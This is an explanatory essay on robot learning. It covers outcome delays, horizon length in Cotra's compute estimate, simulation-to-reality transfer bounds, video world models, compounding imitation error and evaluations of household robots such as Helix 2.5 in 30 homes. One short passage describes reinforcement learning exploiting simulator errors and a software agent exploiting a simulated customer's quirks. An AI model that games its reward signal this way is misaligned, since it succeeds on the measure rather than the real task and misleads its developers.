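Suppose the robot also puts away the leftovers, and its owners want to waste less food. They can judge a new policy only by what they have thrown out after a month. With ten thousand robots instead of one, the developers get ten thousand results a month, so they can detect smaller differences or try a hundred policies at once in a hundred homes each. But a policy that builds on January's results can't start before February. The developers can fit only about twelve successive rounds into a year, or ten if retraining and checking take another week each time.

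Starting a new trial every day doesn't help much, because it only adds parallel lines of experiments, each of which still has to wait a month between rounds. Extra robots can replace extra rounds only when the developers can list the promising policies in advance. If the best policy is among the first hundred they test, they will find it in a month. But if they would only think of it after seeing how three earlier ideas failed, one after another, they need at least four months, however many robots they own.

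Shortening the outcome delay is usually the better remedy. If the developers checked the fridge after three days, they could fit about 120 rounds into a year. But they would then favour policies that save food in the first three days, and they would learn nothing about the cheese that goes mouldy in the second week.

### Horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) expresses a related idea mathematically. It estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), roughly a system that could make the economy grow ten times faster. A central quantity in the estimate is the *effective horizon length*, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to an AI system makes it perform better or worse. This may be one word for a model that predicts the next word, and might be a month of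 meals for the leftovers policy.

In Cotra's formula,

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience at human speed, and *H* is the horizon length in those seconds. *P* is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and *K* and *α* are constants estimated from earlier training runs. *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of data points the model has to go through, each one horizon long. If everything else is equal, a task with a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as many operations to learn as one with a one-second horizon. Cotra thought the horizon for transformative AI could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on the horizon.

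Her smaller example is a model that masters unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network of at least 3 billion parameters, and estimated about 2 × 10^25 operations. By the formula, that corresponds to about 65 billion hours of play.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) used a toy problem to test an open question, whether longer horizons simply multiply the computing needed for training in this way. A network labelled handwritten digits and immediately received 1 point for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers made learning harder by having the training method also spread credit for each point over earlier, unrelated labels, which only added noise. They varied the effective number of steps that shared the credit from 1 to 256. Longer horizons changed the best network size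 for a given computing budget by a factor, but mostly did not change how fast that size grows with the budget. Cotra's formula assumes this pattern, although the experiment had no delayed outcomes. A forum post about the paper, *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, adds that the factor can differ a lot between environments, so it is hard to guess for a task nobody has tried.

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, 2020) also supports the optimists. It proves that for some problems the number of episodes required grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling the length of a task adds very little to that number. The proof covers problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table, which rules out tasks in a real kitchen, and it assumes that the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie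 between 0 and 1. Even where the result holds, an episode that is twice as long still takes twice as long to run.

Cotra herself gives several reasons why the effective horizon may be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program became strong with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because much of its skill lay in fast, local play. A customer service model can learn most of its English from single words, without waiting for the end of the call. People can also reward behaviour that they know will help later, as parents do when they praise a small child for brushing her teeth. A fairly small number of such judgments can train a reward model that then scores a great many attempts. This works as long as people are right about what will help later, and nobody yet has as much experience of living with a kitchen robot as parents have of looking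 after teeth.

The formula counts computation but not elapsed time, which matters for physical work. Cotra notes that training with horizons of several years would take too long in real time, so developers would have to run the model much faster and let people supply only a tiny part of its data. A video-game model can get through 65 billion hours of play this way because the game can run faster too. A robot can't speed up a real kitchen, so if it needs anything like that much practice, it has to get nearly all of it in simulation.

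## When does skill learned in simulation carry over to real machines?

A simulated kitchen avoids most of the delays of a real one, but a policy trained there eventually has to clear a real table, and it usually performs worse than it did in simulation. Roboticists call this loss of performance the *reality gap*.

Simulated practice isn't always fast. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed a simulator that produces realistic camera images while a large vision-language-action model controlled the simulated robots. Eight graphics cards together ran 64 steps per second. The paper's recordings use 25 steps per second of robot time, so the eight cards produced about as much experience as two or three real robots working nonstop. Simulators that leave out the camera images can run much faster.

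### What simulators get wrong

A simulator can accurately compute how a robot arm swings through empty air, using equations known for centuries. Contact is harder to simulate. A shift of a tenth of a millimetre determines whether a finger touches a glass, and friction then determines whether the glass stays in the hand. Simulators usually treat the finger and the glass as rigid shapes and apply a simple rule for friction. They rarely include the film of water and grease that makes a particular glass slippery.

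Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A tea towel can fold in countless ways, and the simulator has to calculate how each part of it pulls on the parts around it. The result depends on the stiffness of that particular cloth, which nobody has measured.

A simulator also stores the exact position of each plate. A real robot has to estimate it from images with noise and glare, and many depth cameras misread transparent glass. Its motors also respond late. If the policy was trained with motors that respond immediately, it may send a correction, detect no change, send another and overshoot.

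Some of the loss comes from a lack of variety in the simulator rather than from its physics. It may contain too few kinds of table, lamp and plate, so a real kitchen looks unlike anything in training. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in simulation by testing 30 policies, first in scenes like those in the demonstrations and then in scenes with new lighting, backgrounds, clutter and objects. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the best score in the familiar scenes, 22.0 out of 100, but scored 1.6 in the new ones. The best score by any policy in the new scenes was 7.0.

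Reinforcement learning can widen the gap because it reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that only the simulator's errors make possible. For example, if simulated fingers can sink slightly into a plate, training may produce a grip that relies on this overlap, which no real hand can copy. Similarly, a software agent could learn to exploit the quirks of a simulated customer.

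### How far a small error can spread

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of how well a policy performs. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator's rewards are correct. A reward *t* steps ahead counts *γ*^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where *γ*, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. The policy's *value* is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, so it can't exceed 1/(1 − *γ*).

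The simulator's error per step is *ε*. It is the largest difference, in any situation, between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next. The lemma measures it as *total variation*, the share of the probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place. Then

value error ≤ *γε* / (1 − *γ*)²

With *γ* = 0.99, the maximum value is 100. An *ε* of 0.001 permits an error of 9.9, or about 10% of the maximum. An *ε* of 0.01 permits an error of 99%, which makes the bound useless, since almost any two policies differ by less than that. (The constant varies between papers. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has an extra factor of 2.)

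This formula exaggerates the danger, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. It adds a fresh error of *ε* at every step, even after the errors have used up all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much the simulation and reality still have in common. After one step they share at least 1 − *ε* of the probability, and after *t* steps at least (1 − *ε*)^*t*. Within the shared part, the policy earns the same rewards in both. In the rest, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step in one world and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives

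value error ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*))

A developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score can lose up to twice this amount compared with the best possible policy, because the chosen policy may look better in the simulator than it really is and the best one may look worse. The table shows each limit as a share of the maximum value, for *γ* = 0.99.

| Error per step (*ε*) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Loss from choosing in the simulator |
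|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |

For a robot that sends ten commands a second, *γ* = 0.99 means looking about ten seconds ahead. As shares of the maximum, both bounds depend on *ε* divided by 1 − *γ*, so a policy that has to look ten times further ahead needs a simulator with a tenth of the error to keep the same relative bounds.

All these figures are worst cases. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches their bound, which proves that the bound cannot be improved. In a kitchen version of the example, the real robot holds a glass forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step. In the simulator, the glass has a small chance of slipping at each step, and once it slips the reward stays at 0. Most errors in a kitchen are milder. If a plate lands a centimetre from where the simulator predicted, the robot can see this and adjust its next movement.

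The simulator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. The version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula* depends on the average error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator, so a badly simulated oven doesn't matter if the robot never opens it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, since a better proof cannot shrink the bound, improvement has to come from how developers build the simulator, for instance by concentrating accuracy where policies need it.

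### Five ways to narrow the gap

Developers usually start by fitting the simulator to measurements of the real robot. They weigh its parts, send commands to its joints, record how it moves, and adjust the simulated robot until it moves the same way. If no simple formula describes the motors, a neural network can learn their behaviour from the recordings, as Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2019 with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. This approach works well for the robot but less well for objects the developers can't measure beforehand, such as the glasses in a stranger's cupboard.

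*Domain randomisation* helps with properties that engineers can't measure. Each simulated episode draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and lighting, and the policy has to cope with all of them. If the ranges are wide enough, a real kitchen falls within the variation the policy has trained on. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trains a robot hand from a single human demonstration, also adds errors and delays to the positions and sizes that the policy receives. However, a policy that must work with both dry and greasy glass may grip everything too hard. Randomisation also can't vary an effect that the simulator doesn't include.

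In 2019, OpenAI used extensive randomisation in simulation to train a humanlike robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A standard solving program worked out the turns, so the policy had to learn only the finger movements. Whenever the policy coped with the current range of simulated conditions, the training system widened it. After the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, the real hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. This was an early sign that skilled finger movements could transfer from simulation to a real hand, but it involved only one object, whose size and shape the engineers knew exactly.

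In *teacher-student training*, a teacher policy first learns in simulation with information that no real robot has, such as the exact friction under each finger. A student policy then learns to choose the same actions from ordinary sensor readings. The student avoids much of the trial and error, but it can't copy decisions that depend on information missing from its sensor readings. *Dex-One2Many* uses a related method, in which only the network that evaluates the policy during training receives the privileged information.

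Developers can also rebuild the real scene in the simulator. *ZeroBot* (2026) describes a robot that has to move an object it has never seen into a given position. A generative model turns a single view of the object into a complete three-dimensional shape, including the side the camera can't see. The robot then practises in many parallel simulations for a few minutes before doing the real task, with no demonstrations or earlier training. If this works for most household objects, the simulator's lack of variety matters much less, because it needs to contain only what is on the table, although a picture still doesn't show how heavy or slippery the object is.

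The last remedy is to fine-tune the policy on a little real data after simulated training. Even a modest number of real episodes contains effects the developers forgot to simulate. However, the robot then needs real-world practice again, and possibly more in every new kind of kitchen.

Some protection can come from outside the policy. In *Dex-One2Many*, the policy outputs only target movements for the palm and fingertips, and a separate controller converts these into joint movements within limits that engineers can change at any time. In one real-world test, those limits prevented damage to the hardware.

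### Why walking transfers better than handling

Four-legged robots trained in simulation have walked over rough ground for years, and walking suits simulation in several ways. The robot's own body matters most, and its makers can measure it. Each foot touches the ground briefly, and the ground is mostly stiff. A robot can walk using only its joint and balance sensors, so the simulated ground may not need to look real. The robot can also correct a slightly wrong step with the next one.

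Handling objects lacks most of these advantages. The robot must handle thousands of objects that belong to somebody else. Its fingers touch them for seconds at a time, and the task depends on what happens during that contact. A dropped glass also resembles the worst case in the simulation lemma, since no later movement can restore the reward. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, makes a similar distinction between walking and handling when he doubts that simulated data will be enough.

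The difference between walking and handling objects is one of degree. A legged robot's contact with ice or loose sand is hard to simulate, while moving a wooden block from one box to another is among the easiest handling tasks.

### Robots that trained only in simulation

Training in simulation has recently worked better for object handling than many roboticists expected. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes MolmoBot, a family of policies trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes. Scripted planners, rather than people, produced the demonstrations, using the simulator's exact data on every object and trying again when they failed. The researchers randomised lights, surfaces, friction, joint damping and camera positions, and disturbed the robot's movements so that the training data would include recoveries.

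MolmoBot's main policy moved objects with a real arm in four settings at two institutions. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials without any training on real robot data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2% in the same settings. A version of MolmoBot with the same design as π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier model, reached 46.5% and clearly beat π0. Since those two models share a design, the simulated data must explain a good part of the result.

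But the MolmoBot team chose these tasks, which were pick-and-place tasks with rigid objects. It left out deformable objects and contact-heavy tasks because it could not simulate them accurately. Doors were also harder. A version of MolmoBot trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. In nine trials with real doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, although hardware faults disrupted the tests.

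More variety didn't always help. In a separate experiment on picking up objects, real-world success rose with the number of demonstrations. Adding more kinds of object to the demonstrations improved the simulated score, but the real-world score soon stopped rising. A developer who looked only at the simulated score would have kept adding objects for little real-world benefit.

Transfer from simulation has had some success on humanoid robots as well. *FetchMan* (2026) reports a policy that walks a humanoid to an object and grasps it using cameras in its head and wrist. The policy succeeded in 73.3% of real trials without real training data. Design details mattered far more on the robot than in simulation. Replacing one image network with another lowered simulated success from 67% to 42%. On the real robot, the weaker network succeeded in 8.3% of grasping trials and in none that also involved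 walking.

Two projects attempt some of the contact that MolmoBot avoids. In *SimToolReal* (2026), a robot hand practised moving a large variety of simulated tool shapes into random positions, then used 12 real tools, from marker pens to hammers, in 24 tasks. It performed as well as policies trained on the particular tool and task. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes a simulation-trained hand that gripped harder or more softly on command and held irregular objects it had not handled before. Because the hand learned this from simulated contact, the result weakens the argument that only real contact can teach a robot to control force, although gripping an irregular object is easier than washing a wine glass.

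Results also vary a lot with the method. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) adapted a video-generating network to control a real arm, using about 800 simulated demonstrations for each task. The arm had an average success rate of 35% at lifting objects, opening drawers and moving things. The paper describes this as an early result.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

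Even if a robot can't learn everything in simulation, developers could save months by testing policies there, as long as the policies that do well in the simulator also do well on a real robot. Researchers usually check this with Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when real scores rise in a perfectly straight line with simulated ones and 0 when there is no linear relation.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses software to turn a two-to-five-minute video of a real scene into a realistic model of the room and its surfaces, usually within half an hour. A physics simulator then handles the contact. Simulated and real results correlated with an average *r* of 0.9, while older simulated benchmarks predicted real performance poorly. Fine-tuning the policies on a small set of simulated demonstrations adapted them to simulated images and improved the agreement. It also means that the tested policy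 is no longer exactly the one that will run on the robot.

*WorldComposer* (2026) tested four types of policy in "digital cousins", virtual scenes that resemble real ones. *DREAM* (2026) ran three policies in reconstructed scenes and on a real robot with objects in matching positions. Chen and colleagues compared simulated and real scores for ten policies, but in different tasks.

| Source | Policies and tasks | Agreement (*r*) |
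|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | General-purpose policies, several real scenes | 0.9 on average |
| *WorldComposer* | Four types of policy, three tasks | 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | Three policies, two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten policies, unmatched tasks | 0.70, calculated from their average scores |

The highest correlations come from the smallest comparison, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would reach an *r* of 0.98 by chance about one time in sixteen. *r* can also be high when the simulator is consistently wrong. In *DREAM*, the simulator ranked the policies correctly but mostly put their success rates 7 to 14 percentage points too low. That is accurate enough to choose between a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time, but not to distinguish a robot that breaks one glass in a hundred from one that breaks one in a thousand.

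Chen and colleagues ranked ten methods in simulation and on real robots, and describe the agreement between the rankings as only partial. π0.5 came first in both. InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on real robots, while X-VLA dropped from second to fifth. The researchers deliberately used different tasks in the two settings, so part of the disagreement reflects the tasks rather than poor simulation. They also trained separate policies for each setting, using simulated demonstrations for one and real demonstrations for the other. Their comparison therefore shows developers whether a good simulated score identifies a good method, but it does not measure the reality gap of any single policy.

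Absolute scores were low in both settings. π0.5 completed 6.9% of the simulated tasks and 12.8% of the real ones. Expert human operators completed 76% and 100%, so simulated tasks can be harder than real ones. Tests on real robots also revealed problems that success rates miss. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or step in, whereas in a simulator this would only have lowered its score.

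Few groups run properly matched tests in simulation and the real world because they take so much work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) converts existing robot videos into simulated scenes, and a full check would require physically rebuilding the furniture, textures and camera positions in those videos. The paper did this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and a third failed in both, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

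### Simulators learned from video

Developers can train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action, instead of programming the physics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how to make one from Veo 2, a model that generates videos from text. Veo first learned from a large collection of videos, images and captions. The researchers then trained it further on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. It learned to generate future camera images from the current ones and a list of the robot's next positions. It generates views from above, from the side and from both wrists together, so that all four show the same scene.

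To test a policy, the researchers give it a real starting image and an instruction. The policy chooses its next movements, the world model generates the resulting images, and the policy responds to them. This cycle repeats until the episode ends. The policy can also practise this way, with a success detector scoring each generated episode and reinforcement learning updating the policy. Practice is riskier than testing because training will again favour any behaviour that the world model wrongly rewards.

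The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a policy attempted five kinds of task with a two-armed robot, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

They also used an image editor to change the scenes, then built the edited scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a different background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most of all. Across these changes, *r* was 0.86. The researchers found that many of the failures happened because the robot ignored the instruction and went for a more familiar object. In one generated video, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

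*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which also models how attempts fail, reports that its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points. Its only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, however, publicly downloadable video models predicted physical interaction poorly and so gave inaccurate estimates of performance.

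Google DeepMind's episodes lasted only eight seconds. Length matters because the model uses its own images as input for its next prediction. If a plate disappears when an arm passes in front of it, it stays missing, and the policy reacts to a table that no longer matches the real one. If such a mistake had a 1% chance of happening each second, about 92% of eight-second episodes would be free of it, but only about 9% of four-minute episodes would be. The kitchen robot needs four minutes to clear a table. A conventional simulator has errors too, but it keeps a list of the objects, so a plate isn't lost when an arm hides it.

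### Experience that nobody recorded

A world model would be most useful for events that are too rare or dangerous to practise. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced one for driving, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with lasers. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Its cars have little or no experience of either, but Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, and Waymo expects that knowledge to carry over.

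The world model's training data may cover such an event even if the robot's own data doesn't. Plenty of people have filmed elephants, and the model can combine what it learned about them with what it learned about roads. This is an advantage over a simulator that contains only what programmers thought to include. But someone still has to check whether the simulated elephant moves like a real one when a car brakes in front of it, and because the event is so rare, there are few real cases to check against.

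A learned model has to extrapolate when an event is missing from its training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma that separates two sources of error: the model's inaccuracy on its training data, and the distance between the policy being tested and the one that collected the data. Skilled operators seldom drop anything when they record demonstrations, so a model trained on their recordings will be least reliable for a clumsy policy, the kind that most needs practice. Adding recordings of failures helps, but someone has to collect them.

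World models can help find dangers even where their predictions are doubtful, as long as people check the results. Google DeepMind's researchers generated scenes with ambiguous instructions and hazards such as knives, hot objects or a person nearby, then looked for unsafe behaviour in the videos. They reproduced some of it with real robots. A false alarm in this kind of search only wastes some testing time, whereas a policy trained on false predictions may repeat the error in someone's home.

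The wet glass is a harder case than the elephant because video doesn't record grip force. A model trained only on video therefore has no force measurements to check its estimates against.

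## How well do robots work in homes they have never seen?

A robot that clears its owner's table every evening may fail in a neighbour's kitchen because it differs from the kitchens in the robot's training data, a problem called distribution shift. The robot's first movements there are less accurate, and these errors lead to situations that are even less familiar.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the people who recorded the demonstrations always reached for a glass from directly above, and the robot's hand arrives two centimetres too far to the left. No demonstration shows how to recover, because no demonstrator made that mistake. The policy has to extrapolate, and a poor extrapolation takes the hand further off course. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

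Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad it can get. In their analysis, a task has *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the situations an expert would reach, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability *ε*. In the worst case, one wrong action leaves the robot somewhere it can't recover from, and it pays the full cost of every remaining step. An error at the first step then costs *T*, an error at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on, which gives

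extra cost ≤ *ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

The average number of steps a robot loses can be of order *εT*², where *ε* is its error rate and *T* is the number of steps in the task. With an error rate of 1%, the robot can lose about 18 steps on average in a 60-step task, and four times as many in a task twice as long.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The robot runs its own policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The policy then trains on the earlier data plus these corrections, and the cycle repeats. If the policy now matches the expert in the situations it reaches, and the expert could recover from any single wrong action with a loss of at most *u* steps, the robot loses only about *uεT* steps, which is of order *εT*. With *u* = 3, the 18 lost steps fall to fewer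 than two. But the expert can't undo a broken glass, so the recovery condition doesn't always hold, and someone has to provide corrections for attempts that happen in real time in a real kitchen.

Robot movements are continuous, so a learned movement almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. For example, an error of a tenth of a millimetre that grows by 10% at every step reaches three centimetres after 60 steps, which is enough to miss a glass. For policies that choose among discrete tokens, as language models do, errors grow at most polynomially.

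If the physical system might be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially. For stable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues give evidence that more sophisticated policies reduce this problem, and they prove that plain imitation avoids it when the expert's data are spread widely enough. The disturbances that MolmoBot's developers added to their simulated demonstrations serve a similar purpose.

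Long chores are difficult even if errors don't grow. If each of 60 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the robot completes 0.99^60, or about 55%, of its attempts. Some household tasks are this long. According to The Decoder, Helix 02, a model from the humanoid robot company Figure, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute demonstration with 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder found no data on its error rates. To finish 60 steps nine times out of ten, a robot needs 99.8% reliability per step, or it needs to notice and repair its mistakes. With 99% reliability per step, repairing nine out of ten mistakes would raise the completion rate from 55% to 94%.

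### A hundred training homes

Training in more homes helps robots work in unfamiliar ones. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes tests in which mobile robots put away dishes, made beds and cleared bedroom floors in homes that were not in the training data. The company varied the number of environments in the training set while keeping its other data sources. Performance rose steadily as environments were added, and after about 100 it came close to that of a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. Most of the remaining errors were therefore ones the robot would probably have made in a familiar home too. Collecting data from 100 homes is manageable, since a team that visited two a week would finish in about a year.

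The company also removed sources of training data one at a time. Every version kept the roughly 400 hours of data from the type of mobile robot used in the tests. In the out-of-distribution test, the robot had to move objects named in the instruction into a drawer, including kinds of objects missing from its training data.

| Training data | In-distribution success | Out-of-distribution success |
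|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| No web data (such as image captions) | 82% | 74% |
| No data from other robots in the older π0 training set | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better out of distribution than in distribution, so the two tests probably differ in difficulty, and results are best compared within each test. Web data mattered only for unfamiliar objects, which it helped the robot recognise. Removing the data from stationary robots did the most harm, even though those robots never drove across a room. Without that data, the robot followed the instruction in only 33% of out-of-distribution cases and succeeded in 31%, so it seems to have failed mostly by going for the wrong object. Much of π0.5's ability came from the data of robots with different bodies, which is evidence against a strong form of the claim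 that skill doesn't carry over from one body to another.

The success rates are lenient because they average over parts of a task, for example by counting the share of objects that reached the right place. A robot with an 83% chance of putting away each toy would clear a floor of 14 toys only about 7% of the time, if its errors were independent.

### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its newer model, Helix 2.5, and counted only complete tasks. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test and gave the robots no new training there, according to posts by its founder, Adcock (2026). Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, a dataset of human behaviour built from videos that people upload through an app (Figure, *Introducing Index*).

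The most detailed account from outside Figure is Park (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, posted on a Korean machine-learning forum. Figure fine-tuned the model separately for three chores, using data from other places, and used one fixed policy per chore in all 30 homes. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in heaps and messed up the beds. For comparison, Figure also trained a second set of policies with the same design and chore data, but starting from random weights.

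| Chore | Rule for success | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
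| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8.3%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the policies without Index, but the counts in its own chart give 8.3%, as Park points out.)

Figure set strict rules in advance and ran the evaluations blind, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). Attempts earned no partial credit and failed whenever a person had to step in for safety. However, Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure also chose the chores and the homes. In *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

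If all the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 61% for Helix 2.5 and about 6% to 11% for the policies without Index. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But trials in the same home share its furniture and lighting, so 420 trials in 30 homes contain less information than trials in 420 homes would. If each home had 14 trials and success rates varied between homes with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the interval for Helix 2.5 would widen to roughly 49% to 64%. These intervals don't account for how Figure picked the homes.

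The comparison shows that Index is far better than no pretraining. It doesn't show that videos of people are better than the web images and robot data that helped π0.5, because the weaker policies lacked those too. A version of Helix 2.5 that started from a pretrained vision-language model, as Helix 02 did, would have been a stronger baseline. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had trained for the same task in the place where Figure tested it. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much data for the task.

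Tidying toys had the lowest score, probably because there were more toys than towels, rather than because toys are harder to handle than cloth. If the robot's errors were independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 or so toys means it managed each one 94% of the time. By the same calculation, it managed each towel only 89% of the time.

Tony Zhao, who runs the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, sharply criticised Figure's result. He pointed out that the robot fails nearly half the time, and wrote that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability. Sunday reports that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns against comparing the two results directly, because each of Figure's trials required four towels in a row. Converting Figure's result to a per-towel rate of 89% makes the two easier to compare, but the companies still tested different items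 in different places.

The rise from 8.3% to 56% is hard to explain unless something the model learned from Index carried over to homes it had never seen. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, argued that Figure's results prove that imitation learning cannot generalise. But he defined generalisation as working in a new place every time, and many people would not meet that standard when making a stranger's bed. Zhao's objection is stronger, because customers pay for finished chores.

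Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest, and used the smaller runs to forecast how well the largest would predict actions. According to Infobae, the forecast missed by 0.54% of the total improvement. The forecast was for prediction error on recorded data, not for how often robots finish chores. The two are related, but a small change in error per step can greatly change the chance of completing 60 steps, so the forecast can't be used to predict when the success rate will rise from 56% to 90%.

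### What works elsewhere, and how fast

Seven months before Figure's trials, Rivière and Denain surveyed robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026). They judged each task by the best robot they could find, humanoid or not. A task is "validated in lab" if robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings, and at the "early research stage" if they have managed only fragments of it.

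| Household task | Stage in February 2026 | Speed compared with a person | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Slow, with some videos sped up tenfold | New homes and items, by Physical Intelligence's account |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Towels about 5 times slower, jeans at least 10 | 50 new items in a new home |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | From about 40% slower to at least 4 times slower | Some parts of the task, by company accounts |
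| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | About 10 times slower | Essentially untested |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Up to 2 times slower | None |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A sandwich took 2.5 times as long | None |

None of the six had reached even a pilot deployment. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck because most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They advise readers not to assume transfer unless somebody has shown it. Helix 2.5 has since strengthened the evidence for tidying, towels and beds, but it does not change the bottom four rows.

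Speed is less of a concern, because a robot that works while its owner is out can be five times slower than a person and still be worth having. Figure's Helix 2.5 may already be fast enough by that standard. In the company's videos, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half and folded four towels in just over five minutes, as 智东西 (Zhidongxi) reports in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

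Outside the home, robots do best where people can control the surroundings or where small positioning errors do no harm, as in food delivery. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that commercial warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable. Folding can be just as reliable if the items are uniform. DYNA Robotics reports that one of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. It also reports that its robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months.

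Any such survey may soon be out of date. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whose towel example Brooks borrowed, set robots a series of everyday challenges that he expected to stay difficult for longer than they did. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with cameras and a simple gripper. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks without it, after people had steered them through each one hundreds of times.

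That weakens Brooks's case for touch, at least for tasks with plenty of demonstrations. But Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots averaged only about 52% reliability on these challenges. The company also showed the key working in two locks, but gave no evidence that the skill transfers to others.

### A robot with a person on call

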